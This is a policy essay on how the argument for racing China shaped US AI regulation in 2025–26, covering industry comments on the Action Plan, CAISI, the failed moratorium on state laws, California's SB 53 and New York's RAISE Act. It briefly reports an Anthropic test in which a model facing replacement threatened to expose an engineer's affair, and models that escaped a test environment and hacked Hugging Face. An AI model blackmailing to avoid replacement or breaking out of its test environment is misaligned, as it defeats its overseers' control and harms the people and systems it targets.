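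Anthropic supported its case with an experiment on DeepSeek's R1. The model answered most of the questions Anthropic's staff asked about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a serious danger, but it worried that a later model might be more capable and just as willing to answer, and that anyone could download it. The government would then need to test the model quickly, wherever it came from. Lehane had also complained that DeepSeek's models gave harmful instructions more readily than others, but he drew no conclusion about testing American models.

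Anthropic's other main request was for tighter export controls. It wanted to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip weaker than the best American ones for initial training but very good at producing text, which training like R1's requires because the model has to produce many answers. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host large data centres with American chips. Separately, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

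Some of these requests contradict each other. The diffusion rule let buyers in second-tier countries order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic thought the limit was too high, OpenAI wanted far fewer countries in that tier, and Google thought the rule burdened American cloud companies too much. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on some model weights, while Meta argued that restricting open weights would let China win the race. Each position suited the company that took it. Meta publishes its weights, Google rents out computing abroad, and Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells no chips. Since all four companies described a contest America had to win, a company's business was a better guide to its requests than its view of China, though four companies are too few to prove a general rule.

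Platformer suspects that Anthropic was presenting its safety concerns as national security concerns to get them past a hostile administration. Advocates outside the industry also used the language of national security. ARI (2025) asked the government to use the AI Safety Institute "to protect national security" by watching for biological and cyber capabilities and testing foreign models. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, offered ways to "deny advantages to adversaries". An organisation of state legislators quoted by Mintz defended state AI laws as bipartisan models that Congress could learn from.

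The table also includes Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 campaign against SB 1047, for comparison.

| Organisation | What it asked for | How it used China or the race | Had it asked before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption in return for voluntary testing; fair use; looser chip rules for friendly countries; power and government contracts | Listed state laws and copyright limits among China's advantages | Yes, mostly in OpenAI's January Blueprint |
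| Google | Preemption for frontier models; access to training data; lighter export rules | Spoke of a global competition; named China on patents | On patents, yes; on copyright too, in comments to the Copyright Office in 2023 |
| Meta | Freedom to publish model weights; fair use by executive order | Said limits on open models would let DeepSeek set the standard | Yes, according to Platformer |
| Anthropic | Government testing; tighter chip controls; 50 gigawatts of power | Wanted to widen the American lead; used R1 as a reason for testing | Partly: its chief executive proposed restricting chips in October 2024 |
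| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 campaign | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | Warned that the bill would let China take the lead | Yes |
| ARI | A role for the AI Safety Institute in tracking dangerous capabilities | Spoke of national security and foreign models | It was defending federal oversight a week earlier |

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute wrote guidance and tested models, some of them before release. It could not require companies to submit models or block their release. By the time of the consultation its future was in doubt, and Platformer wrote that the Trump administration was gutting it.

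On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had too often been presented as national security measures. The centre would be the industry's main government contact for testing and would keep making voluntary agreements with developers. It would look for demonstrable risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick also told it to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

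This was close to the single "front door" that OpenAI had asked for, though without preemption. It also kept the testing that Anthropic and ARI wanted to preserve. The change repealed no safety rules, because the institute had never had any to enforce. But by dropping the word "safety", the administration showed developers and other governments what it wanted the centre to emphasise. The threat from China helps explain why the centre would test foreign systems, but Lutnick's complaint about censorship was the same one Trump had made against Biden's order in 2023.

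### State laws and federal money

The administration published the Action Plan on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, begins with the statement that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

Three weeks before the AI Action Plan was released, the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president can't preempt state law by publishing a strategy, so the plan relied on federal funding instead. In the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the plan says Washington should not direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but should also respect states' right to pass "prudent laws". The White House budget office would work with agencies to make sure they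 considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary money, and limited funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective.

*White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy*, by the law firm White & Case, compares this clause with the failed moratorium. The clause is much weaker, because it covers only money that agencies already have discretion over, and only as far as existing law allows. It could still deter states, because the administration did not define "burdensome", and a governor deciding whether to sign a bill could not be sure which grants were at risk. ARI liked much of the plan but warned in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that restricting funds risked alienating Republicans who value state autonomy.

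The plan also directed the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If they did, the commission might have an argument for overriding some of them. The plan directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review the investigations it had begun under Biden and try to change or cancel any settlement that "unduly" burdened AI innovation.

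In this part of the plan, the administration justified cutting red tape by the need to "maintain global leadership", without naming China. The plan does name China elsewhere, in passages about China's growing electricity grid, its influence on technical standards abroad and the need to test its models. The administration based one of the reviews on an order of 31 January that told agencies to cut regulations across government, most of which have nothing to do with AI or China. A White House with that policy would probably have looked for AI rules to remove even without a Chinese rival.

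### Which requests the administration adopted

Nearly everyone who asked for electricity and data centres got at least part of what they wanted. The plan recommends exempting some data centre work from environmental review, offering federal land and strengthening the grid. It does not include Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts. It also tells agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit access to frontier models, which helps all the companies that sell those models.

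Meta got support for open models, which the administration said had "geostrategic value", and a statement that developers should decide whether to release their weights. The plan's "full-stack" export packages, in which consortia of companies would sell allies chips, models and software together, resemble OpenAI's idea of winning foreign markets. Anthropic got plans for better enforcement of chip export controls, including features that reveal a chip's location. But the plan does not mention Nvidia's H20 chip, which the administration had just agreed to let the company sell to China again.

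The plan includes neither of the exemptions OpenAI had tied most closely to China. It doesn't offer preemption in exchange for voluntary tests, and it doesn't address whether training is fair use. The diffusion rule was no longer at issue because the administration had announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

Some of the plan's measures had little to do with what the companies wanted. It called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, and for federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A developer that wants government business would therefore have to satisfy officials that its model is politically neutral. Neutrality is hard to define and could be expensive to demonstrate, but the administration evidently did not think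 this burden would let China win.

### The safety measures that stayed

The plan's third part directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, American models are the most capable, so their dangers are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have. The plan thus treats the American lead as a reason to test American models. However, CAISI would do this work "in partnership with" developers, and the administration did not propose giving it the power to demand a model.

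CAISI was also to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and whether they contained back doors that would make them dangerous in power grids or other critical systems. It would help agencies run their own evaluations and prepare to respond when an AI system fails.

The AI Action Plan acknowledged that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It proposed a programme led by DARPA on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on methods for keeping AI systems under control, and on making them harder to trick. It argued that a military commander can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that had itself argued for federal work on interpretability, welcomed this agenda.

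The plan comes closest to a binding safety rule in its section on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. The administration wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and to enforce the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Yet it continued to rely on voluntary promises from the developers of AI models that might help someone design a pathogen. A supporter could answer that screening DNA orders is a proven and cheap check at the point where a weapon becomes physical, while tests of AI models are still immature. That justifies starting with DNA, but the immaturity of the tests is also a reason to collect better evidence from AI developers. Biden's order had required the largest developers to report their safety tests.

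The "beat China" argument was therefore compatible with a fair amount of safety work. ARI thought many of the plan's provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. But none of these provisions would have required a developer to test a model, report a risk or delay a release.

### Whether the comments made a difference

Several organisations saw their own ideas in the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, although it still wanted strict export controls and a transparency standard. In a further submission to the same office in October, OpenAI (2025) said it was "pleased" that the plan recognised the importance of AI, and it pressed for more electricity.

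A match between a request and a policy doesn't prove that the request led to the policy. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, before the consultation opened, and he would very likely have supported more power for data centres whatever the companies wrote. More specific matches are stronger evidence of influence. Lehane asked the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and under the plan, CAISI is to look for back doors and "malign foreign influence". Anthropic wanted channels for sharing threat intelligence like those that protect critical infrastructure, and the plan creates a centre of that kind for AI. But others among the 10,068 commenters may have made the same suggestions, or officials may already have had them in mind. A convincing test would compare drafts from before and after the consultation, and check whether unusual requests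 were more likely to succeed when a large company made them.

The plan probably left out preemption and fair use because preemption needed Congress and fair use was a matter for the courts, not because the China argument had failed to persuade the White House. In his launch-day speech, Trump called for a single federal standard for AI in place of fifty state ones. He also said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book and article their models learned from, and that China was not doing so.

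## Why did the ban on state AI laws pass the House and fail in the Senate?

The House passed a moratorium on state AI laws in May, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it, three weeks before Trump called for a single federal standard on AI. The moratorium was the broadest attempt of 2025 to pass a law based on the China argument, because it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules. A think tank had proposed the idea a year earlier.

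### The "learning period"

Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that had liked Vance's speech in Paris. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation, and the next week he presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024), he asked Congress to block new AI agencies, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state laws that interfered with a national market. His moratorium would have limited new federal rules as well as state ones. Existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still have applied to AI, and states would have kept authority over some of their traditional fields, such as education and insurance.

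He testified that "if fear-based policies impede America's AI development and diffusion, then China wins." In his original article, he used the race with China to explain why Congress should act at once. But the two main benefits he listed for a moratorium don't depend on China. It would give small firms and open-source developers "breathing space" and officials time to learn which problems needed rules.

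His precedents weren't about China either. One was a 1998 law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, and the other was a 2004 law that limited federal rules on commercial human spaceflight. The spaceflight law is the closer parallel because it held back safety rules. But those rules were for the people on board, who accept the risk in writing, and regulators kept their power to protect people on the ground. Job applicants screened by AI usually haven't accepted any such risk.

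In April 2025 Thierer took the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which wrote the moratorium a month later. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) said he would rather Congress overrode state AI laws outright, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework and proposed the moratorium instead. He linked the proposal to a "heated competition with China" and quoted the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, who had said in March that America had to win the battle against China and so must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates". Thierer then repeated word for word the two benefits he had listed in 2024.

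China made Thierer's proposal more urgent, but he would probably have made it anyway, since he works for an institute that promotes limited government. Guthrie's motive is harder to judge. He gave China as his reason before his committee had written anything, so it could have driven his decision. But he also wanted to spare companies "duplicative and burdensome" rules, and a Republican chairman might well have wanted that without a Chinese rival.

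### The hearing of 8 May

Cruz held his "Winning the AI Race" hearing three days before the House committee published its text. The witnesses were Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

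Cruz said that America had to beat China and could choose either its own tradition of free enterprise or Europe's "command and control policies". His evidence was nearly all about Europe. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50% larger, mainly because of technology and shale. He credited the light regulation of the 1990s, including the ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. Even if he was right about Europe, this is weak evidence about China, which had regulated its AI companies and still narrowed the gap with America.

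Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wanted to beat China, but she thought some rules would help. "We are going to move fast because we are going to set standards," she said, comparing AI standards to the shared protocols that let the internet grow. In the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, her side argued that America would win the race through exports, public investment and work with allies. She proposed a "tech NATO" of five democracies that would tell other countries not to buy from suppliers with government back doors.

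Cruz replied that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. When Cantwell asked whether NIST, the government's standards agency, needed to set AI standards, three of the four witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

In his most quoted answer, Altman told Cruz that a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the EU's would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but Cruz's question was narrower than that. The EU AI Act doesn't require a government to approve a general-purpose model before its release, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said nobody on his side was proposing such a system. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought "some policy is good", but had become more afraid of policy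 that went too far.

Altman said that American models were the best but that their lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", and he called DeepSeek "not a huge deal". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he wrote that he hoped American-led AI would prevail over an authoritarian version. The statement did not mention state laws, although OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption two months earlier.

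The witnesses gave few figures for how much regulation delayed them, and the delays Smith and Altman described did not involve state AI laws. Smith's figures came from building data centres. He said Microsoft could usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. Altman complained that new products reached European users months late, which is a delay in selling a model rather than in developing it.

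At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but liked the idea of "one federal approach" with a light touch. Su wanted a federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation". Smith wanted to give the federal government time to lead on issues like product safety and pre-release reviews. All of them expected some federal policy to replace the state laws, and none mentioned China in these answers.

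### A clause in a budget bill

The House committee published its clause on 11 May and approved it that week as Section 43201 of H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supported the ban, quotes the text. The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The committee exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Before the final vote, Republicans also exempted laws that carried criminal penalties.

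The ban was broader than Thierer's proposal because it covered laws already in force as well as new ones, but narrower because it put no limit on federal agencies. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, compares rules on AI developers to telling Ford what cars it may build, and rules on the use of AI to speed limits. Most state laws regulate use. Lichfield says Thierer's original plan dealt only with developers. This slightly oversimplifies Thierer's position, because by April he was also targeting laws like Colorado's, which covers companies that use AI in hiring or housing.

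The difference in scope matters for the China argument because the House clause would have covered many laws that have little to do with the AI race with China, such as Tennessee's law against cloning a singer's voice.

The committee put the ban in H.R. 1, a budget bill, because the Senate could pass that bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. H.R. 1 also contained Trump's tax cuts, money for border enforcement and cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, so few members probably based their vote on the AI clause.

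The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present and no Democrat in favor. In June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, said that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no if she had. Without her vote, the bill would have failed unless the leadership had found another. The House vote therefore shows only that the clause did not stop Republicans from passing a bill they wanted. If the China argument influenced anyone at this stage, it was the few people who decided what went into the text.

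### The case for the ban

Adam Thierer combined the supporters' main arguments in his May testimony to a House subcommittee (*Adam Thierer Testimony*). He said European and state rules were squeezing American developers and would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions, duties and liability threats. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending by then. Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote that a fragmented approach would "only empower America's global competitors".

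The argument that small firms can least afford to comply is a good one against some state laws. But the state bills that bore most directly on the race with China were about frontier models, and they tended to exempt small firms. California's SB 1047, for example, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The argument about small firms therefore best fits laws on the use of AI, while the China argument fits laws on the most powerful developers, so supporters needed both to justify a ban on all of these laws.

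They also argued that most harms were already illegal. An employer who discriminates by race breaks the law with or without an algorithm, and several state attorneys general had said that existing laws apply to AI. Lichfield accepts this argument in some cases but doubts that those laws cover every harm a new general-purpose technology might cause.

The fourth argument, from an article published by AEI, a conservative think tank, was that a moratorium would put pressure on Congress to act. According to the article, lawmakers could use state activity as a reason to avoid hard decisions. But a moratorium could just as easily have reduced the pressure. Companies want a federal law partly because it would spare them fifty state ones. If Congress had suspended the state laws first, companies would have had less reason to accept federal duties in return, at least for ten years.

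The ban also had some Democratic support. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, endorsed a moratorium even though he had signed his own state's AI law. According to *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025), Polis shared Cruz's concern about falling behind China. But in the passages Thierer quotes, Polis complains about compliance costs and asks for a "cohesive federal approach".

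### The case against it

In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban. In late June, 17 Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. More than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, also opposed it in an open letter, according to Lichfield. In the Senate, nearly all Democrats and some Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, were against the ban.

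Many of them objected that the federal government had nothing to replace the state laws it would suspend. In The Washington Post's *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, researchers from New York University pointed out that 41 states had enacted AI laws in 2024 while Congress had done little. Dozens of states had debated or passed laws on fake intimate images before Congress passed its own, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. The researchers argued that any later federal law would be worse if states could not try out rules first.

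Opponents could also point to older state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get explicit consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate about Chinese competitors also concerned facial recognition.

Republican governors and attorneys general also objected that the ban took power away from the states. Their party had long defended the right of states to make their own laws, and many of the AI laws at issue came from Republican legislatures. Parents' groups worried about chatbots and fake sexual images of children, while musicians and actors worried about copies of their voices and faces. Tennessee, where country music is a major industry, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers from voice cloning.

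### How opponents answered the China argument

Most opponents did not deny that there was a race. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, wanted democracies to stay well ahead of China. But on 5 June he argued against the moratorium in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that he sympathised with worries about a patchwork of state laws, and particularly about China. To address the worries about China, he proposed restricting its access to advanced chips and using AI more in national defence.

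Amodei thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year ban would last far longer than anyone could foresee. He described a test in which Anthropic told its newest model that it would soon be replaced, and let it find emails suggesting that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the engineer if it was replaced. The scenario was artificial and extreme, but Amodei used it to argue that companies should have to look for such behaviour and tell the public what they found.

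He proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most capable models to publish their policies for testing and reducing serious risks, and to say what they had done before each release. Large companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did some of this voluntarily, but he argued that they might stop as models grew more powerful unless the law required them to continue. Under his proposal, states could pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime, and the federal standard could later replace them.

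Anthropic had been publishing its policies while competing at the frontier, which weakens the claim that a rule requiring this would let China win. A supporter of the ban could still object that Amodei was asking for rules his own company already followed, which would require little change from it and might burden a rival. In Paris, Vance had raised this suspicion about large companies.

The New York University researchers conceded more, accepting that worries about overregulation were "warranted" because AI mattered to the economy and national security, and that some state proposals would probably harm innovation. They thought the remedy was to see which state rules worked. This is a sensible reply if a bad law delays AI development by a few months and a legislature can repeal it, but it is weaker if a short delay could decide the race, as Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024.

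Schatz answered differently at the hearing, saying that the country needed to understand "what we're racing for" and that the aim was for American values to prevail. On this view, protections for children or artists can be part of what America is trying to win. Cruz had also said that the winner's values would shape AI, so the disagreement was partly over which values the country should be willing to slow down for.

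### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Under the Byrd rule, which applies in the Senate but not the House, a senator can object to a provision in a budget bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws had little effect on federal spending, so it would probably have been removed.

On 5 June, Cruz's committee published a version that made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted money from a $42 billion programme to extend fast internet to poorly served areas would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. After discussions with the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, Cruz narrowed the condition to $500 million of new money. Cantwell and other opponents argued that the wording could still put the older grants at risk.

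The change weakened the ban as a policy against China. If the condition applied only to the new money, the average state stood to lose about $10 million by keeping its laws. California, with its large budget, could easily have turned the money down, yet it was home to most of the leading American developers and had come closest to regulating frontier models. A poor rural state that badly needed broadband would have been under more pressure to comply, but its laws were much less likely to affect the race with China.

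### Five years, with exceptions

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had criticised the ban earlier in June because of its effect on children and performers. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

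Critics thought that this condition might cancel the exemptions. A law against AI voice cloning burdens AI more than other technology by design. A company could have argued in court that the burden was disproportionate, and a state facing such a lawsuit might not have enforced the law. Defenders could answer that courts read such words in context and would be reluctant to make an exemption meaningless. Blackburn had to decide whether to risk the ELVIS Act on how courts would read the condition.

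Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, she warned that the provision could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups. She wanted Congress to pass federal protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law, before it stopped states from making their own. That night she joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision.

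Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, the Associated Press reported. He blamed its defeat on people and groups who "hated the moratorium". His list included China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but not the Republican governors and attorneys general.

### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium at about four in the morning on 1 July, during a long session of votes on the budget bill. Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

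Cruz had not changed his mind about state AI laws. Republicans held 53 seats, so the amendment to remove the ban needed only four Republican votes if every Democrat and independent supported it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and Hawley and others were opposed, the ban's supporters were unlikely to win. A senator who voted to keep the ban would have gone on record against child safety groups, and perhaps against their own governor, without saving the ban. The leadership also wanted to finish Trump's tax bill that week.

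The vote therefore proves only that the ban's supporters no longer thought it worth defending. Probably far fewer than 99 senators opposed the ban itself. If Cruz was right about the compromise, most Republicans would have voted for a five-year version two days earlier, but he had an interest in saying so, and no vote tested the claim. Party loyalty and pressure from Trump might also have been enough to win those votes, with little influence from the China argument.

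*Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI*, a RealClearPolicy opinion piece by Andrew Langer of the Institute for Liberty, blamed Congress for leaving the industry with a patchwork of state laws just as China was catching up. Much of the article is about DeepSeek collecting Americans' data for Beijing. That is a reason to restrict a Chinese app, but a moratorium on state AI laws would not have affected the data collection.

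### What outweighed China

The negotiations are better evidence of why the ban failed than the final vote count. To save the ban, Cruz halved its length and exempted laws protecting children and performers. He was evidently looking for votes that the China argument had not won him. Blackburn and Hawley were among the Senate's sternest critics of Beijing, and in January Hawley had introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China almost entirely. A lack of concern about China therefore does not explain why the argument did not persuade them.

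Senators also had concerns in their own states. Blackburn could name the Tennessee law that the ban threatened and the musicians who had asked for that law. A loss to China was a distant prospect with many possible causes, and the ban's supporters could not say how many months any state law would delay an American laboratory. A senator who voted for the ban would have had to explain that vote to parents, artists and officials in their state much sooner.

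The ban's defeat does not show that the China argument would lose to every other consideration. The Senate never voted on a ban limited to frontier models, where the argument is strongest and few children's advocates or musicians would have had a direct stake. It also never voted on preemption with a federal standard, which Altman, Smith and Amodei had all said, in different ways, they could accept. Someone who fully believed that America was in a race with China could still want a federal law in place before the state laws lapsed, which is what Blackburn asked for.

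## How was the argument used after the Senate vote?

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 left the states free to regulate AI, and within six months California and New York each enacted a law on frontier models. Opponents of state rules warned that China would benefit. Trump repeated the warning in November when he asked Congress to try preemption again. After that attempt failed, he signed an executive order.

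### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, on the principle of "trust but verify". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, put their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September.

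The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

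The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state confidential summaries about models it uses internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

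Legislators had already narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The law sets no safety standard that a model must pass and gives the state no power to stop a release. A company can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the law adds no waiting period.

Companies have to spend staff time on testing and writing, but the bill's sponsors argued that they were already doing most of this voluntarily (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). A more serious worry is that the published documents could help Chinese rivals, but the law lets companies black out trade secrets and anything whose release would harm cybersecurity or national security. It also requires them to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, which should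 appeal to anyone worried about China.

OpenAI had used the China argument while the bill was before the legislature. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened American competitors "with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. The letter did not mention SB 53.

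Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and Lehane said the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering. If OpenAI could follow those requirements in Europe without losing to China, similar ones in California were unlikely to make it lose. His argument therefore applied only where California's rules differed from the European code. His position was very different from that of Cruz, who had warned in May about "European-style regulations".

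Anthropic supported SB 53, while several business groups, including TechNet, opposed it. The state Senate passed an early version 37–0 and the final one 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Newsom and Wiener present the law as a balance between safety and innovation, and neither mentions China.

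A year later, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. In July 2026, its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

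OpenAI was now asking for rules that it said would slow research. China had not become a weaker competitor, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only that July. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals but might also be necessary. Either motive would explain OpenAI's change of position better than a new view of China.

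### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law and signed it in December. The signed law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

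Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran the main campaign against the act. Fortune (2025) reported that at its launch in August 2025, the fund promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In November its leaders told CNBC that the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". Their statement, as quoted in a copy of the report on Newsio (2025), also called the act part of a patchwork of state laws. Hochul weakened that complaint somewhat when she brought the act closer to SB 53, because a company can reuse much of the same paperwork in both states.

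Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that regulation did not have to slow innovation. He was running for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 after the fund spent heavily against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the result is weak evidence of whether voters believed the warning about China.

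### The defence bill

On 18 November 2025, Trump called on Congress to replace "50 State Regulatory Regimes" with one federal standard. He said that state rules threatened economic growth and that some states wanted to produce "Woke AI". Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that without a federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

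Trump suggested putting the measure in the annual defence policy bill or passing it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was already trying to add it to the defence bill, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). Congress passes the bill every year, and few members want to vote against it. The defence bill also suited the China argument better than the summer's budget bill had, because supporters could present preemption as a matter of national security.

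Much of the opposition was the same as in the summer. Senators Blackburn and Hawley still wanted states to be able to protect children from chatbots, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, came out against the plan on the day of Trump's post. Three days later, the California Attorney General (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that the state's experience showed "commonsense state regulations can coexist with cutting edge innovation", citing California's privacy law and the state's 32 leading AI companies. This is decent evidence that moderate regulation does not drive the industry away, but the companies grew before California had any rules on frontier models.

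Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. By then the president had made the China argument himself, and his allies had tied it to a bill about national defence, but it still did not persuade enough of the people who had resisted in June. There was no vote on the measure, so nobody knows how many members the argument persuaded.

### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In the text published in the Federal Register, he wrote that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that "to win", its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not name China in the order, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes his November post about China catching up.

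He made three specific complaints about state laws: a patchwork of them makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some force companies to build ideological bias into models; and some regulate business outside the state's borders. Only the first complaint is about speed. His one example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make models produce false results. That law regulates how companies use AI, not how they train frontier models.

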